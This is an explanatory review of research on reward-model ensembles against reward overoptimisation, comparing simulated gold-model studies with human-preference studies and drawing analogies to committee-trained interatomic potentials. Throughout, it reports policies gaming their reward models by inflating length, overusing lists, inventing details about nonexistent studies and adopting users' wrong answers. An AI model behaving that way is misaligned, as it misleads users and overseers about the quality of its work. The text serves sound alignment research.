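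The experiment tested selection by ensemble disagreement against random choice and two other rules. Uncertainty sampling chose the comparison with a predicted preference closest to 50%. Thompson sampling picked one ensemble member at random and chose the option to which that member assigned the highest reward. Over five training runs, none of the three rules was significantly better than random choice.

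Uncertainty sampling can select pairs of equally good summaries. An accurate model predicts 50% for such a pair, but the label is essentially random and adds almost nothing. The variance rule should avoid these pairs, because accurate members would all predict 50%. This makes its failure more interesting than that of uncertainty sampling.

To investigate the failure, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted preferences as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels from this model, so they could calculate the exact error of every prediction. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was about 0.25 with three members and was highest, at 0.36, with 42. Resampling the data made no significant difference. They conclude that poor uncertainty estimates were largely responsible for the failure, although the ensemble's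 average predictions were well calibrated.

Gleave and Irving suggest that the cause is the shared pretrained network. Training on a few thousand comparisons works only because each reward model stays close to its starting point, which also keeps the ensemble members similar to one another. They propose pretraining several networks separately but did not test this.

Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, suspect that summarisation was too narrow a task and that disagreement would be more informative on open-ended questions. They did not use their ensembles to select labels, so this remains a guess. Gleave and Irving also acknowledge that choosing examples at random may be hard to beat when the examples are so alike.

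Two features of the experiment made a gain hard to detect. A model of this size trained on all 92,858 comparisons agreed with the human labels only 61.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so there was little room for one selection rule to beat another. The experiment also selected less strictly than DP-GEN, choosing the best of 16 candidates where DP-GEN selected 0.03%. Gleave and Irving add that newly written pairs of summaries might have been more informative than any in the dataset. Their result is good evidence against this kind of ensemble on this task, but weak evidence against active selection of comparisons in general.

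### What a new label costs and reveals

A weak correlation between disagreement and error can't by itself explain why the loop seems to work for potentials but failed in this test. Mehdi and colleagues' committee had a rank correlation of only 0.229 between spread and error on molecules, slightly below Gleave and Irving's lowest figure. The two studies measure error differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they aren't evidence that disagreement tracks error much better in potentials. The labels differ far more between the two fields than these correlations do.

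A DFT calculation on 100 atoms returns one energy and 300 force components, and repeating it with the same settings gives nearly the same numbers. A preference label records only which of two responses one person preferred. It carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.12 bits if people pick the better response 70% of the time, so even a perfectly chosen comparison adds little.

One DFT calculation is also enough to show that a committee was wrong and by how much, but one preference label is not. If an ensemble gives response A a 70% chance of being preferred and the annotator chooses B, the ensemble may still be right, since this should happen 30% of the time. Distinguishing a true preference of 50% from the predicted 70% would take about 25 independent judgements of the same pair, or about two hours of work at five minutes each. Both kinds of label can also have systematic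 errors, which a later section covers.

DFT calculations take a lot of computing time but hardly any human work. DP-GEN submits them to a computing cluster, resubmits failed jobs up to three times, and collects the results. The copper potential needed so many DFT calculations that one person would take about 16 weeks to judge the same number of comparisons. During reinforcement learning, the policy keeps producing new kinds of response, so labels for its earlier responses become less relevant. Developers who can't wait for people to judge the new responses can immediately lower the reward based on the ensemble's disagreement.

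## Reward-model ensembles tested against a simulated judge

Lowering the reward wherever an ensemble disagrees helps only if the responses that lose reward are mostly worse than their scores suggest. To check this, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses at every stage of optimisation, too many for people to judge. The earliest tests of reward-model ensembles against overoptimisation therefore used a gold reward model in place of human judges.

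### The gold-model design

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project as their gold reward model. A policy generated pairs of responses, and they always labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way and kept a tenth for validation. On the rest, they trained smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then optimised a policy against each proxy. They scored the optimised responses with the gold model so they could plot true reward against KL divergence.

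Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a different curve from the one for best-of-$n$ selection:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ to achieve the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then accurately predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

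Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also calculated what purely random error would do. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality $q$ plus independent noise $e$, and both follow normal distributions. For every point by which a response's proxy score exceeds the average, its true quality exceeds the average by an expected

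$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\operatorname{Var}(q)+\operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

points. If noise and quality vary equally, half of the apparent gain is real. By the correlation formulas given earlier, averaging five reward models would raise this to 83% if their errors were independent, but only to 52% if the errors had a correlation of 0.9.

In this model the gold score never falls, however strong the optimisation, so the observed fall needs another explanation. Extreme errors may be more common than a normal distribution predicts, or the proxy may have learned a rule that stops working on unfamiliar responses. Gao and colleagues think the second is the main cause, and give a learned preference for long answers as an example.

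### Five reward models and three rules

Coste and colleagues applied this design to ensembles in 2023, using models that were small even then. Their policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The proxies, also based on Pythia, had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The gold model, from a research toolkit called AlpacaFarm, was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences.

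The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled each pair. Because human annotators typically disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, Coste and colleagues also made a second dataset with a random 25% of the labels reversed. The five members of each ensemble shared a backbone and a dataset, so those trained on the second dataset all had the same reversed labels.

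They tested three of the rules described earlier: the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. They used up to 12,500 responses per prompt for best-of-$n$ selection, and 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small increments, for reinforcement learning.

In best-of-$n$ selection with 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% in final gold score with accurate labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the mean's gold score eventually fell with noisy labels. The test with accurate labels was mild, since Coste and colleagues found it hard to produce overoptimisation by best-of-$n$ without noise.

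The percentages are hard to interpret because a reward scale has no natural zero, and moving the zero changes every percentage. Win rates don't depend on where the zero is. With noisy labels and 12,500 candidates, the ensemble's pick had a higher gold score than a single model's pick in 57.8% of cases using the mean, 58.3% using the minimum and 58.2% using the variance penalty. Although the mean overoptimised, its win rate at that point was within 0.5 percentage points of the other two rules.

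The choice of rule mattered more in reinforcement learning. The table gives win rates against single reward models for the smallest and largest proxies, with noisy labels.

| Proxy size | Best-of-$n$, mean | Best-of-$n$, variance penalty | PPO, mean | PPO, variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Even the minimum and the variance penalty prevented overoptimisation in PPO only when combined with a KL penalty. A small KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which constrained the policy so much that its final gold score was considerably lower.

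With the small KL penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed near their best even when Coste and colleagues extended training to 10,000 steps. They conclude that ensembles remove the need to stop training early. That slightly overstates the result, because the KL penalty also limits how far the policy moves, and gold scores would stay just as flat if the policy had almost stopped changing.

Ensembles of four reward models did about as well as ensembles of five in most cases, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse. The variance penalty worked across a wide range of multipliers.

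### Which errors the ensembles removed

If the five members were identical, all three rules would return the score of a single model. The gains must therefore come from errors that differ between members. These differences were surprisingly large, given that the members shared a pretrained network, training data and even wrong labels.

Ensembles may have helped more with noisy labels partly because the same wrong labels can produce different errors in each member. The reversed labels follow no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising individual examples. Its random seed affects which examples it memorises and how this changes its other scores. Coste and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

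The single reward models also differed in how easily the policy could exploit them. Among the 44-million-parameter models trained on accurate labels, the policy did not overoptimise the one with the worst validation loss, but it did overoptimise some with better losses. A developer who picked a single model by validation loss could therefore have picked one that was easy to exploit, and using an ensemble removes the need to pick.

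When PPO maximised the members' mean score, the policy exploited the members, and the variance of their scores grew almost threefold with accurate labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. This growth is good evidence that optimisation leads the policy towards responses on which the members disagree. With the variance penalty, the variance grew only slightly, by about 20% in the noisy case. This is weaker evidence that the responses improved, because the penalty rewards the policy for keeping the variance low. The evidence that they improved comes from the gold score.

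Some of the published sample answers contain mistakes that none of the ensemble rules removed. One prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained against a single reward model gave a long, very repetitive answer. The three ensemble-trained policies gave less repetitive answers, but they put the airport 35, 43 and 70 miles away, and the third also placed it east of the city. Seattle-Tacoma airport is about 14 miles south of the city centre. One prompt can't show how common such errors were, but small reward models probably can't detect a wrong distance, and training five of them with different seeds doesn't help.

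### What the simulation leaves out

The gold model both labels the training data and measures the final quality, so by definition its labels contain no systematic error. Real labels can be wrong in a consistent direction. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, which measures the gap between the reward model and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want.

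A gold model can contain human biases. Both of the gold models described above learned from human preferences, so if annotators overrated confident answers, the gold models probably do too. The experiment would then count that bias as part of true quality. The proxies would learn to favour confident answers, the policy would give more of them, and the gold score would rise, so the result would look like a success. To measure the harm, an experimenter would need labels from a biased judge and a separate measure of quality without the same bias.

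Random label errors are easy for an ensemble to handle. If a quarter of labels are reversed at random, the better response still wins 75% of the time, and a reward model can learn the correct order with enough data. A consistent bias can make the worse response win most of the time for some kinds of prompt, and every member then learns the bias from more data. Coste and colleagues found their largest gains with random noise, whose effects averaging can reduce.

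The largest proxy in the ensemble study had less than a fifth of the gold model's parameters, so limited capacity could account for much of its error. Developers can use much larger reward models, whose remaining errors may be more alike. Gao and colleagues warn that the simulation may not transfer to real training because reward models' errors can be correlated. If the gold model shares a mistake with the proxy, the gold score won't reflect the harm from exploiting it.

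### Repetitions with newer models

Later studies mostly confirm that optimisation against an imperfect reward eventually stops improving true quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the work to methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score, the formula for reinforcement learning still fitted well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

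In 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the best-of-$n$ experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy's highest gold score fitted the square-root rule mentioned earlier, which predicts only about 40% more gain from this 500-fold increase in data. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. The study trained no policies and tested no ensembles.

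The same problem occurs when the reward comes from a rubric, a list of criteria for grading a response. In a medical test from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

There is less evidence on ensembles. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) largely followed the procedure of Coste and colleagues, using TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and ensembles of four. It compared the ensembles with a new method that trains several specialised copies of parts of one network, then averages their weights into a single reward model. In PPO, the merged model generally reached higher gold scores than ensembles using the mean, the minimum or the variance penalty, though its gold score also fell after its peak.

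This is not a strict repetition, because Fu and Xue trained the proxies and the 13-billion-parameter gold model on the same human preferences instead of using the gold model to label the proxies' data. Their reward models were also weak. In a separate accuracy test on preferences about helpfulness, the single model was correct 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the ensembles were correct about 55% of the time.

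Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent test in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained proxy reward models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 families on labels from two gold models, each with about 8 billion parameters. During reinforcement learning, the gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, and by the end 41% to 66% of the proxy's gain had no matching gain in gold score. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty. With a weaker penalty, the gold score declined slightly.

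They also trained a Qwen policy on the lower of two proxies' scores, with one proxy based on Qwen and the other on Llama. Two separate language-model judges preferred its responses to those of the initial policy 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained on the Qwen proxy alone. The mixed pair did worse even though members from different families should share fewer errors than members that differ only in their seeds.

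The two proxies had different faults. Policies trained against the Qwen proxy invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in at least 97% of test questions. Those trained against the Llama proxy often avoided factual questions and explained how to look up the answer. The Qwen policy's responses averaged 420 tokens (words or parts of words) when trained against the Qwen proxy, 847 against the Llama proxy and 728 against the minimum of the two. Training against the minimum may therefore have kept much of the Llama proxy's tendency to reward long answers. Wang and colleagues put both proxies' scores on a common overall scale, but offsets for individual prompts could still have affected which score was lower.

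The result gives reason for caution about the minimum rule more than about ensembles in general. It comes from two training runs with two reward models, and the study did not test a mean or a variance penalty. None of these newer studies repeats the full 2023 comparison with models from 2025 or 2026.

Wang and colleagues also found that both proxies made the same error. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the proxies gave responses that adopted it about the same reward as responses that did not, although the gold scores of those that adopted it were 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The training prompts rarely contained false suggestions, so the proxies had little chance to learn the gold models' penalty from the labels. Combining the two proxies' scores can't correct this error, but adding labelled examples of such prompts might.

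## Reward-model ensembles trained on human preferences

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested ensembles on data labeled by people instead of by a gold model, and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

### Twenty-five reward models for each task and size

They pretrained T5 language models at three sizes, base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion), with five different seeds per size. The pretraining text came only from C4, a large corpus of web pages. For each task, they then trained every pretrained network as a reward model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The members of a finetune ensemble come from the same pretrained network, while those of a pretrain ensemble come from five different ones.

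The three tasks were summarisation, helpfulness and factuality. For summarisation, the reward models learned from human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. For helpfulness, they learned from human comparisons of a digital assistant's replies. Half of the 44,000 examples in that dataset went to the reward models and half to the policy. For factuality, the policy wrote short summaries of news articles, and the reward models scored whether the article supported each summary. These reward models learned from pairs of texts labelled by whether one follows from the other.

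Eisenstein and colleagues used a T5-large model as the policy for summaries and a small version of Google's PaLM 2 for dialogue. They optimised these policies by best-of-$n$ selection, with up to 64 summaries or 32 replies per prompt, and by reinforcement learning with several strengths of KL penalty.

They used two automatic judges instead of human raters. One was a reward model built on the larger T5-XXL and trained on the same data as the ensembles. The other was a large PaLM 2 model that had not seen these data and was prompted to pick the better of two responses. They showed it each pair eight times in each order, to cancel any bias towards the response shown first, and took the majority verdict. Because this took so much computation, they used PaLM 2 only to evaluate policies optimised against XL reward models.

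### Similar accuracy but different choices

The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out examples like the training data. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of their accuracy.

| Size | Summaries | Helpfulness | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| Large | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| XL | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |
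| XXL (judge only) | 79.5% | 71.5% | 92.9% |

These figures would not help a developer choose between two reward models of the same size, but the models often selected different responses as the best of many. With 64 candidate summaries, two XL reward models built on the same pretrained network picked the same one 43% of the time, and two built on different networks did so 26% of the time. Random picks would match less than 2% of the time.

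When reward models select different summaries, the difference is not necessarily an error, since several of the 64 may be about equally good. Scoring each selected summary with the other reward models is a more informative test. The next table shows how far the selected summary scored above an average candidate, both on the reward model that selected it and on the others.

| Size | Selecting model | Others from the same pretrained network | Others from different pretrained networks |
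|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| Large | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| XL | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

At the XL size, about 76% of the apparent gain also appeared in the scores of reward models built on other pretrained networks. For reward models built on the same network, the figure was 89%, because their scores counted part of the selecting model's error as quality. Just over half of the gain missing from the other-network scores came from the shared pretrained network rather than the later training. At the smaller sizes, this share was more than 70%, and in the helpfulness task it was between 41% and 64%. A finetune ensemble can't average this part of the error away, because all its members have it.

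The scores in the table understate the true error because they count any mistake shared by all 25 reward models as a confirmed gain. The disagreements also grew after a policy was trained with reinforcement learning against a single reward model.

### Gains from the two kinds of ensemble

For best-of-64 summaries at the XL size, Eisenstein and colleagues measured how often T5-XXL scored the selected summary above one from the initial policy. The win rate was 85.3% for the average single reward model, 87.3% for finetune ensembles and 90.0% for pretrain ensembles. Averaging over finetuning seeds raised the win rate by 2 percentage points, and using five different pretrained networks instead of a shared one raised it by another 2.7.

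Pretrain ensembles performed best at every size on both preference tasks. With PaLM 2 as the judge, ensembles were significantly better than single reward models on both tasks, but pretrain ensembles were significantly better than finetune ensembles only for summaries, not for helpfulness.

A pretrain ensemble of five large models did about as well as a single XL model. Its win rate was 85.0% on summaries, compared with 85.3% for the XL model, and 79.2% on helpfulness, compared with 77.9%. The five large models together have somewhat more parameters than one XL model, so a developer with enough computation for either has no strong reason here to prefer the ensemble. Ensembles of XL models did better than either.

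Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further from their starting points, and quality sometimes fell. The table gives T5-XXL's average score for summaries as the coefficient of the KL penalty fell from 0.03 to 0.01, which loosened the constraint on the policy. The ensembles in the table used the plain mean.

| Size of reward models | Single | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
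| Base | −0.46 → −1.78 | −0.46 → −1.31 | −0.34 → −0.82 |
| Large | 1.51 → 1.43 | 1.66 → 1.56 | 1.85 → 2.04 |
| XL | 1.59 → 1.73 | 2.09 → 2.36 | 2.00 → 2.37 |

With base-size reward models, every policy got worse when it had more freedom, though the pretrain ensemble's policy declined least. At the large size, only the pretrain ensemble's policy still improved. By this judge's scores, pretrain ensembles led to overoptimisation only with the smallest models. At the XL size, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same under the mean, but the pretrain ensemble scored clearly higher under the median (2.43 against 2.21).

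In the factuality task, ensembles improved only slightly on single reward models, and whether the members shared a pretrained network made little difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that very short summaries are a simple way to score well on all the reward models in this task.

### How much of the gain came from disagreement

In best-of-$n$ win rates at the XL size, as judged by T5-XXL, the plain mean, which ignores disagreement, did as well as or better than the rules that use it. The ensemble's ability to detect doubtful responses may therefore not explain these improvements.

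| Rule | Summaries, finetune | Summaries, pretrain | Helpfulness, finetune | Helpfulness, pretrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 87.3% | 90.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 89.5% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| Median | 86.7% | 88.9% | 79.0% | 79.8% |
| Minimum | 86.8% | 88.3% | 78.8% | 79.2% |

In the helpfulness task, subtracting the standard deviation lowered the win rate by more than different pretraining raised it. A pretrain ensemble with this penalty had a lower win rate (79.7%) than a finetune ensemble without it (80.5%). The cautious rules helped slightly only in summarization with the smallest reward models, where the penalty raised the pretrain ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may be a bigger problem at that size.

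Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging, which cancels errors that differ between members and doesn't require measuring the spread. Pretraining the members differently helps because they then share less of their error. The overall level of disagreement still indicates how much averaging can help, but a penalty has to single out the individual responses that are overrated to improve on the mean. Gleave and Irving had already found only a weak correlation between spread and error in reward models for summaries.

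The penalty was no more dependable in reinforcement learning. In the helpfulness task, with base-size reward models and a KL coefficient of 0.025, a single reward model gave an average T5-XXL score of −0.35. The pretrain ensemble scored 1.22 with the mean but 0.64 with the penalty. For the finetune ensemble, the penalty raised the score slightly, from 0.04 to 0.24.

Offsets between the reward models may have put the cautious rules at a disadvantage. The training penalty meant to remove these offsets was small, and any that remained would affect every rule except the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues also tested only one strength of penalty for disagreement, a full standard deviation, and a milder one might have done better. Still, the cautious rules also showed no clear advantage over the mean in Afrin and Shihab's small test on school mathematics.

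### A judge that shares the training data

The two judge models gave different pictures of how much reward hacking occurred. For policies trained against XL ensembles, the average T5-XXL score kept rising as the KL penalty weakened. PaLM 2's judgments showed more cases in which the win rate fell as the policy moved further from its starting point.

T5-XXL was trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models it was used to check. If those comparisons slightly overrated long summaries, T5-XXL probably learned to overrate them too, and would then score the policy's extra length as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that evaluating with such a model can overestimate performance. They raise a similar concern about an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues, who trained one reward model to guide the policy and another, on separate comparisons, to measure the result. Both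 reward models started from base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may have understated the reward hacking.

A developer who tests a policy with a reward model trained on held-out comparisons from the same dataset has the same problem. Holding out data prevents this reward model from memorising the same examples as the original, but any pattern that runs through the whole dataset will be in the training data of both.

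The comparison doesn't prove that the shared data caused the gap, because PaLM 2 also had different pretraining and compared responses in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. It also doesn't show that PaLM 2's judgments were correct. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that GPT-4, used as a judge, strongly favoured every kind of formatting tested, including lists, and that several open preference models had similar biases. One of those models had been trained further to remove other biases, and its preference for lists had become stronger. If PaLM 2 also favours lists, it would have missed some of the hacking in the helpfulness task, where lists were the main symptom.

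### Faults that ensembling did not stop

Average scores can hide a fault that the judge shares with the reward models, so Eisenstein and colleagues also examined the responses. They found five ways in which the trained policies differed sharply from both the initial policy and the preference data. They measured each during training, using large-size reward models and the mean of a pretrain ensemble.

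| Task | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Share of replies in list format rose to about 50%, from about 8% in the preference data |
| Summaries | Length doubled |
| Summaries | Longest stretch of text copied from the post doubled |
| Factuality | Summaries quickly became shorter |
| Factuality | Far fewer summaries contained numbers |

The faults appeared in policies trained against individual members as well as against the ensemble. They probably have different causes, which affects what a better ensemble could do about them.

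In the summary data, people preferred responses that were slightly longer and copied slightly more. Reward models that learn this preference correctly can still cause problems, because optimisation extends it far beyond the lengths that people compared. Growing disagreement between the models may not prevent this. In an invented example, five reward models add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for every extra 100 characters. The mean then rises by 1 point per 100 characters, the minimum by 0.8, and the mean minus the standard deviation by 0.86. All three keep rising without limit, although the members' scores move further apart. A variance penalty grows with the square of the extra length and eventually outweighs the rise in the mean, but with a multiplier of 0.5 the score stops rising only after 5,000 extra characters.

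The lists are harder to explain, because about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the data had this format. People had not favored lists overall, so the reward models' preference for them must have come from something else, perhaps a feature that tends to accompany lists, or pretraining. The evidence that all members shared this fault is also weaker. Lists rose to about 50% of replies from the policies trained against three of the five members, but not from those trained against the other two. This doesn't prove that those two reward models scored lists lower. If they did, using the minimum score might have prevented the fault where the mean did not, but the published analysis covers only the mean.

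In the factuality task, the reward models may have been right. A summary that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict the article, and one that omits a number cannot get it wrong. But the reward did not measure informativeness, which readers also want. Five perfect judges of factual support would agree that the short, vague summary was safe, so disagreement within an ensemble trained for this task could not reveal this omission.

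The summaries also show that a judge trained on the same data as the reward models can be misleading. With large-size reward models and a KL coefficient of 0.01, the summaries doubled in length. At the same setting, the pretrain ensemble's policy scored 2.04 with T5-XXL as the judge, its best result for that size when the ensemble's rewards were averaged.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain the failures by arguing that an ensemble's disagreement is informative for only some responses. Members tend to disagree near the decision boundary, where a response could plausibly count as good or bad. Far from the training data, they may all continue the same trend, and optimisation moves the policy into those regions. In one published example, every member gave a high score to a wordy reply that did not answer the user's question. The carbon potentials behaved similarly, as their spread came to understate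 the error when the crystal left the region covered by the training data. The explanation is plausible, but the reward-model study did not measure how the members' disagreement over lists or long summaries changed during training.

They expect dropout and other methods that ignore distance from the training data to fail in the same way, and propose methods that measure this distance directly. This is close to what D-optimality does for potentials. A distance measure should have caught the doubled summaries, which were far longer than typical summaries in the preference data. But a policy that improves a great deal will also produce responses unlike the training data, and a distance measure alone would penalise these too, limiting the policy's improvement.

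### Why the simulated study was more optimistic

Coste and colleagues wrote that cautious ensemble rules "practically eliminate" overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues describe their own result as more negative. The two claims partly concern different settings. Coste and colleagues were describing best-of-$n$ selection, and for reinforcement learning they also needed a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ with at most 64 candidates, or about 3.2 nats of KL, compared with 8.4 in Coste and colleagues' simulated study. Under reinforcement learning they saw quality fall outright, even though all their runs included a KL penalty. The penalty coefficients aren't comparable between the studies because the reward scales differ.

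The makeup of the ensembles doesn't explain the difference either. The members in the simulated study all shared a pretrained network, which should have made them less effective than a pretrain ensemble. The study's largest reward models were also smaller, at 1.3 billion parameters against 3 billion.

The most important difference is probably the source of the labels. In the simulation, the gold model defined what was correct, so any preference learned accurately from its labels was correct too. Human comparisons can slightly favour longer summaries, but nobody would endorse that preference if it made a summary twice as long. The later study's closest equivalent to a gold model is T5-XXL, which shares its labels with the ensembles. Its scores showed no overoptimisation with large and XL pretrain ensembles at any strength of KL penalty. The two studies therefore mostly agree when their results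 are measured in similar ways, and the later study's more negative conclusion comes largely from the evaluation by PaLM 2 and the examination of the responses.

Two other choices made the simulated test milder. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on pairs of responses from the policy's own starting point, so the training data resembled the text the reward models would first have to score. In the helpfulness task, people compared replies written by a separate model with 52 billion parameters, and the much smaller policy may have written differently from the outset. Coste and colleagues also tracked quality throughout each training run. Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained a new policy for each KL coefficient until it had roughly converged, arguing that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have reached the highest reward possible at its distance from the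 starting point. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

### Small models and a single corpus

Without new human ratings, it is uncertain how much worse people would have found the responses that PaLM 2 marked down. Eisenstein and colleagues cite evidence that prompted language models' judgements correlate well with human ones, but this is weak evidence about responses optimised to the point of reward hacking. The analysis of the five faults also covers only one size of reward model.

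Reward models have since grown. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, takes its reward from a single model with 8 billion parameters and subtracts a penalty proportional to the length of the response. This penalty directly targets one error that reward models are known to share, but developers have to know about the error beforehand. It is not known whether five models of that size would still agree about lists or long answers. At the XL size (3 billion parameters), reward models built from different pretrained networks still chose different summaries about three quarters of the time, so pretraining still made a difference at that size.

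The pretrain ensembles were also less varied than they could have been. Their members shared an architecture, a training method and a corpus, and differed only in their random initial weights and samples of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, two families of open models, favour different values, and traced the difference to the pretrained networks. The difference persisted when the later training used the same amount of data from the same source. Five networks pretrained on C4 may well share such biases, and members from different model families might not.

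Few developers can afford to pretrain five networks for an ensemble, although Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 networks they pretrained. Most would have to start from existing models, which are less varied than they appear. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that in December 2024, half of the 30 highest-ranked reward models on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, were built on Llama 3 models.

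## What happens when something searches against the committee

An error that all members share does no harm until some process reaches an input where it matters. Simulations, structure searches and policies in training all use the model's predictions to generate its next inputs, so the model's errors affect which inputs come up. Chepkasov and colleagues treat how researchers generate candidates as a separate design choice from the rule for choosing which to label.

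### How errors affect the inputs

Molecular dynamics at a fixed temperature $T$ visits a configuration with a probability proportional to $e^{-E/k_BT}$, where $E$ is its energy and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. If a potential predicts an energy 0.1 eV too low for one configuration, a long simulation at 300 K visits it about 48 times as often as it should, relative to configurations with correct energies. At 1,000 K the factor is about 3. An energy that is 0.1 eV too high makes the configuration rarer by the same factor, so the simulation seldom encounters that error, though it may miss an important state.

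A relaxation moves the atoms downhill in predicted energy until the forces vanish. A structure search repeats this from many starting points and keeps the structure with the lowest predicted energy. This is like a simulation at zero temperature, and it favours structures whose energies the potential underestimates.

A policy does the same with overestimated rewards. The KL-penalised objective for reinforcement learning has an exact solution for each prompt,

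$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which has the same form as the simulation's formula, with the negative reward in place of the energy and the KL coefficient $\beta$ in place of the temperature. Take the coefficients from Coste and colleagues' experiments, 0.2 for a single reward model and 0.01 for an ensemble. At the exact solution, a reward that is 0.1 too high makes a response 1.6 times as likely with the larger coefficient and about 22,000 times as likely with the smaller one. Real training stops well short of this solution, but it moves in that direction.

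### False minima

In regions where they lack training data, potentials can have deep energy minima that don't exist in reality. These are sometimes called holes, and a simulation that falls into one can get stuck or become numerically unstable (van der Oord, Sachs and colleagues, 2022, *Hyperactive Learning for Data-Driven Interatomic Potentials*).

A false minimum can also look plausible. Pitfield, Christiansen and Hammer (2025), in *Active Δ-learning with universal potentials for global structure optimization*, looked for the most stable form of silver sulphide clusters with 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 units of Ag₂S. They ran exhaustive searches with three foundation potentials, CHGNet, MACE-MP0 and MACE-MPA, and then relaxed the lowest-energy structure from each search with DFT. This missed the structure with the lowest known DFT energy in nine of the 15 cases. Eight of those misses were among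 the three larger sizes, which have far more possible arrangements. For the largest cluster, the searches with all three potentials gave chemically sensible structures that were about 1 eV or more too high in energy.

For the cluster with eight units, searches with CHGNet and MACE-MP0 found the same wrong arrangement. The two potentials have different architectures but were trained on the same database of 1.58 million structures. The search with MACE-MPA, which was trained on additional data, found a different wrong arrangement. Pitfield and colleagues did not combine the potentials into a committee, but a user who compared only the CHGNet and MACE-MP0 results would have seen agreement that wrongly suggested the arrangement was correct.

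### A penalty that works until the search finds a shared error

An invented example with five reward models shows how a penalty for disagreement can work against such a search. The penalised score is the mean of their scores minus 0.5 times the variance.

| Response | True quality | Scores | Mean | Variance | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Bad | 14, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 2 | 36 | −16 |
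| C | Bad | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

If the policy has produced only A and B, the mean selects B because one member greatly overestimates it, and the penalty correctly changes the choice to A. Once C is among the candidates, the penalised score, the plain mean, the median and the minimum all select C. A stronger penalty makes no difference, because C's variance is zero.

The penalty can also replace one bad response with another. If all five models scored C at 1.5 instead of 3, the mean would select B and the penalised score would select C. This would look like an improvement in an evaluation that counted only cases of large disagreement.

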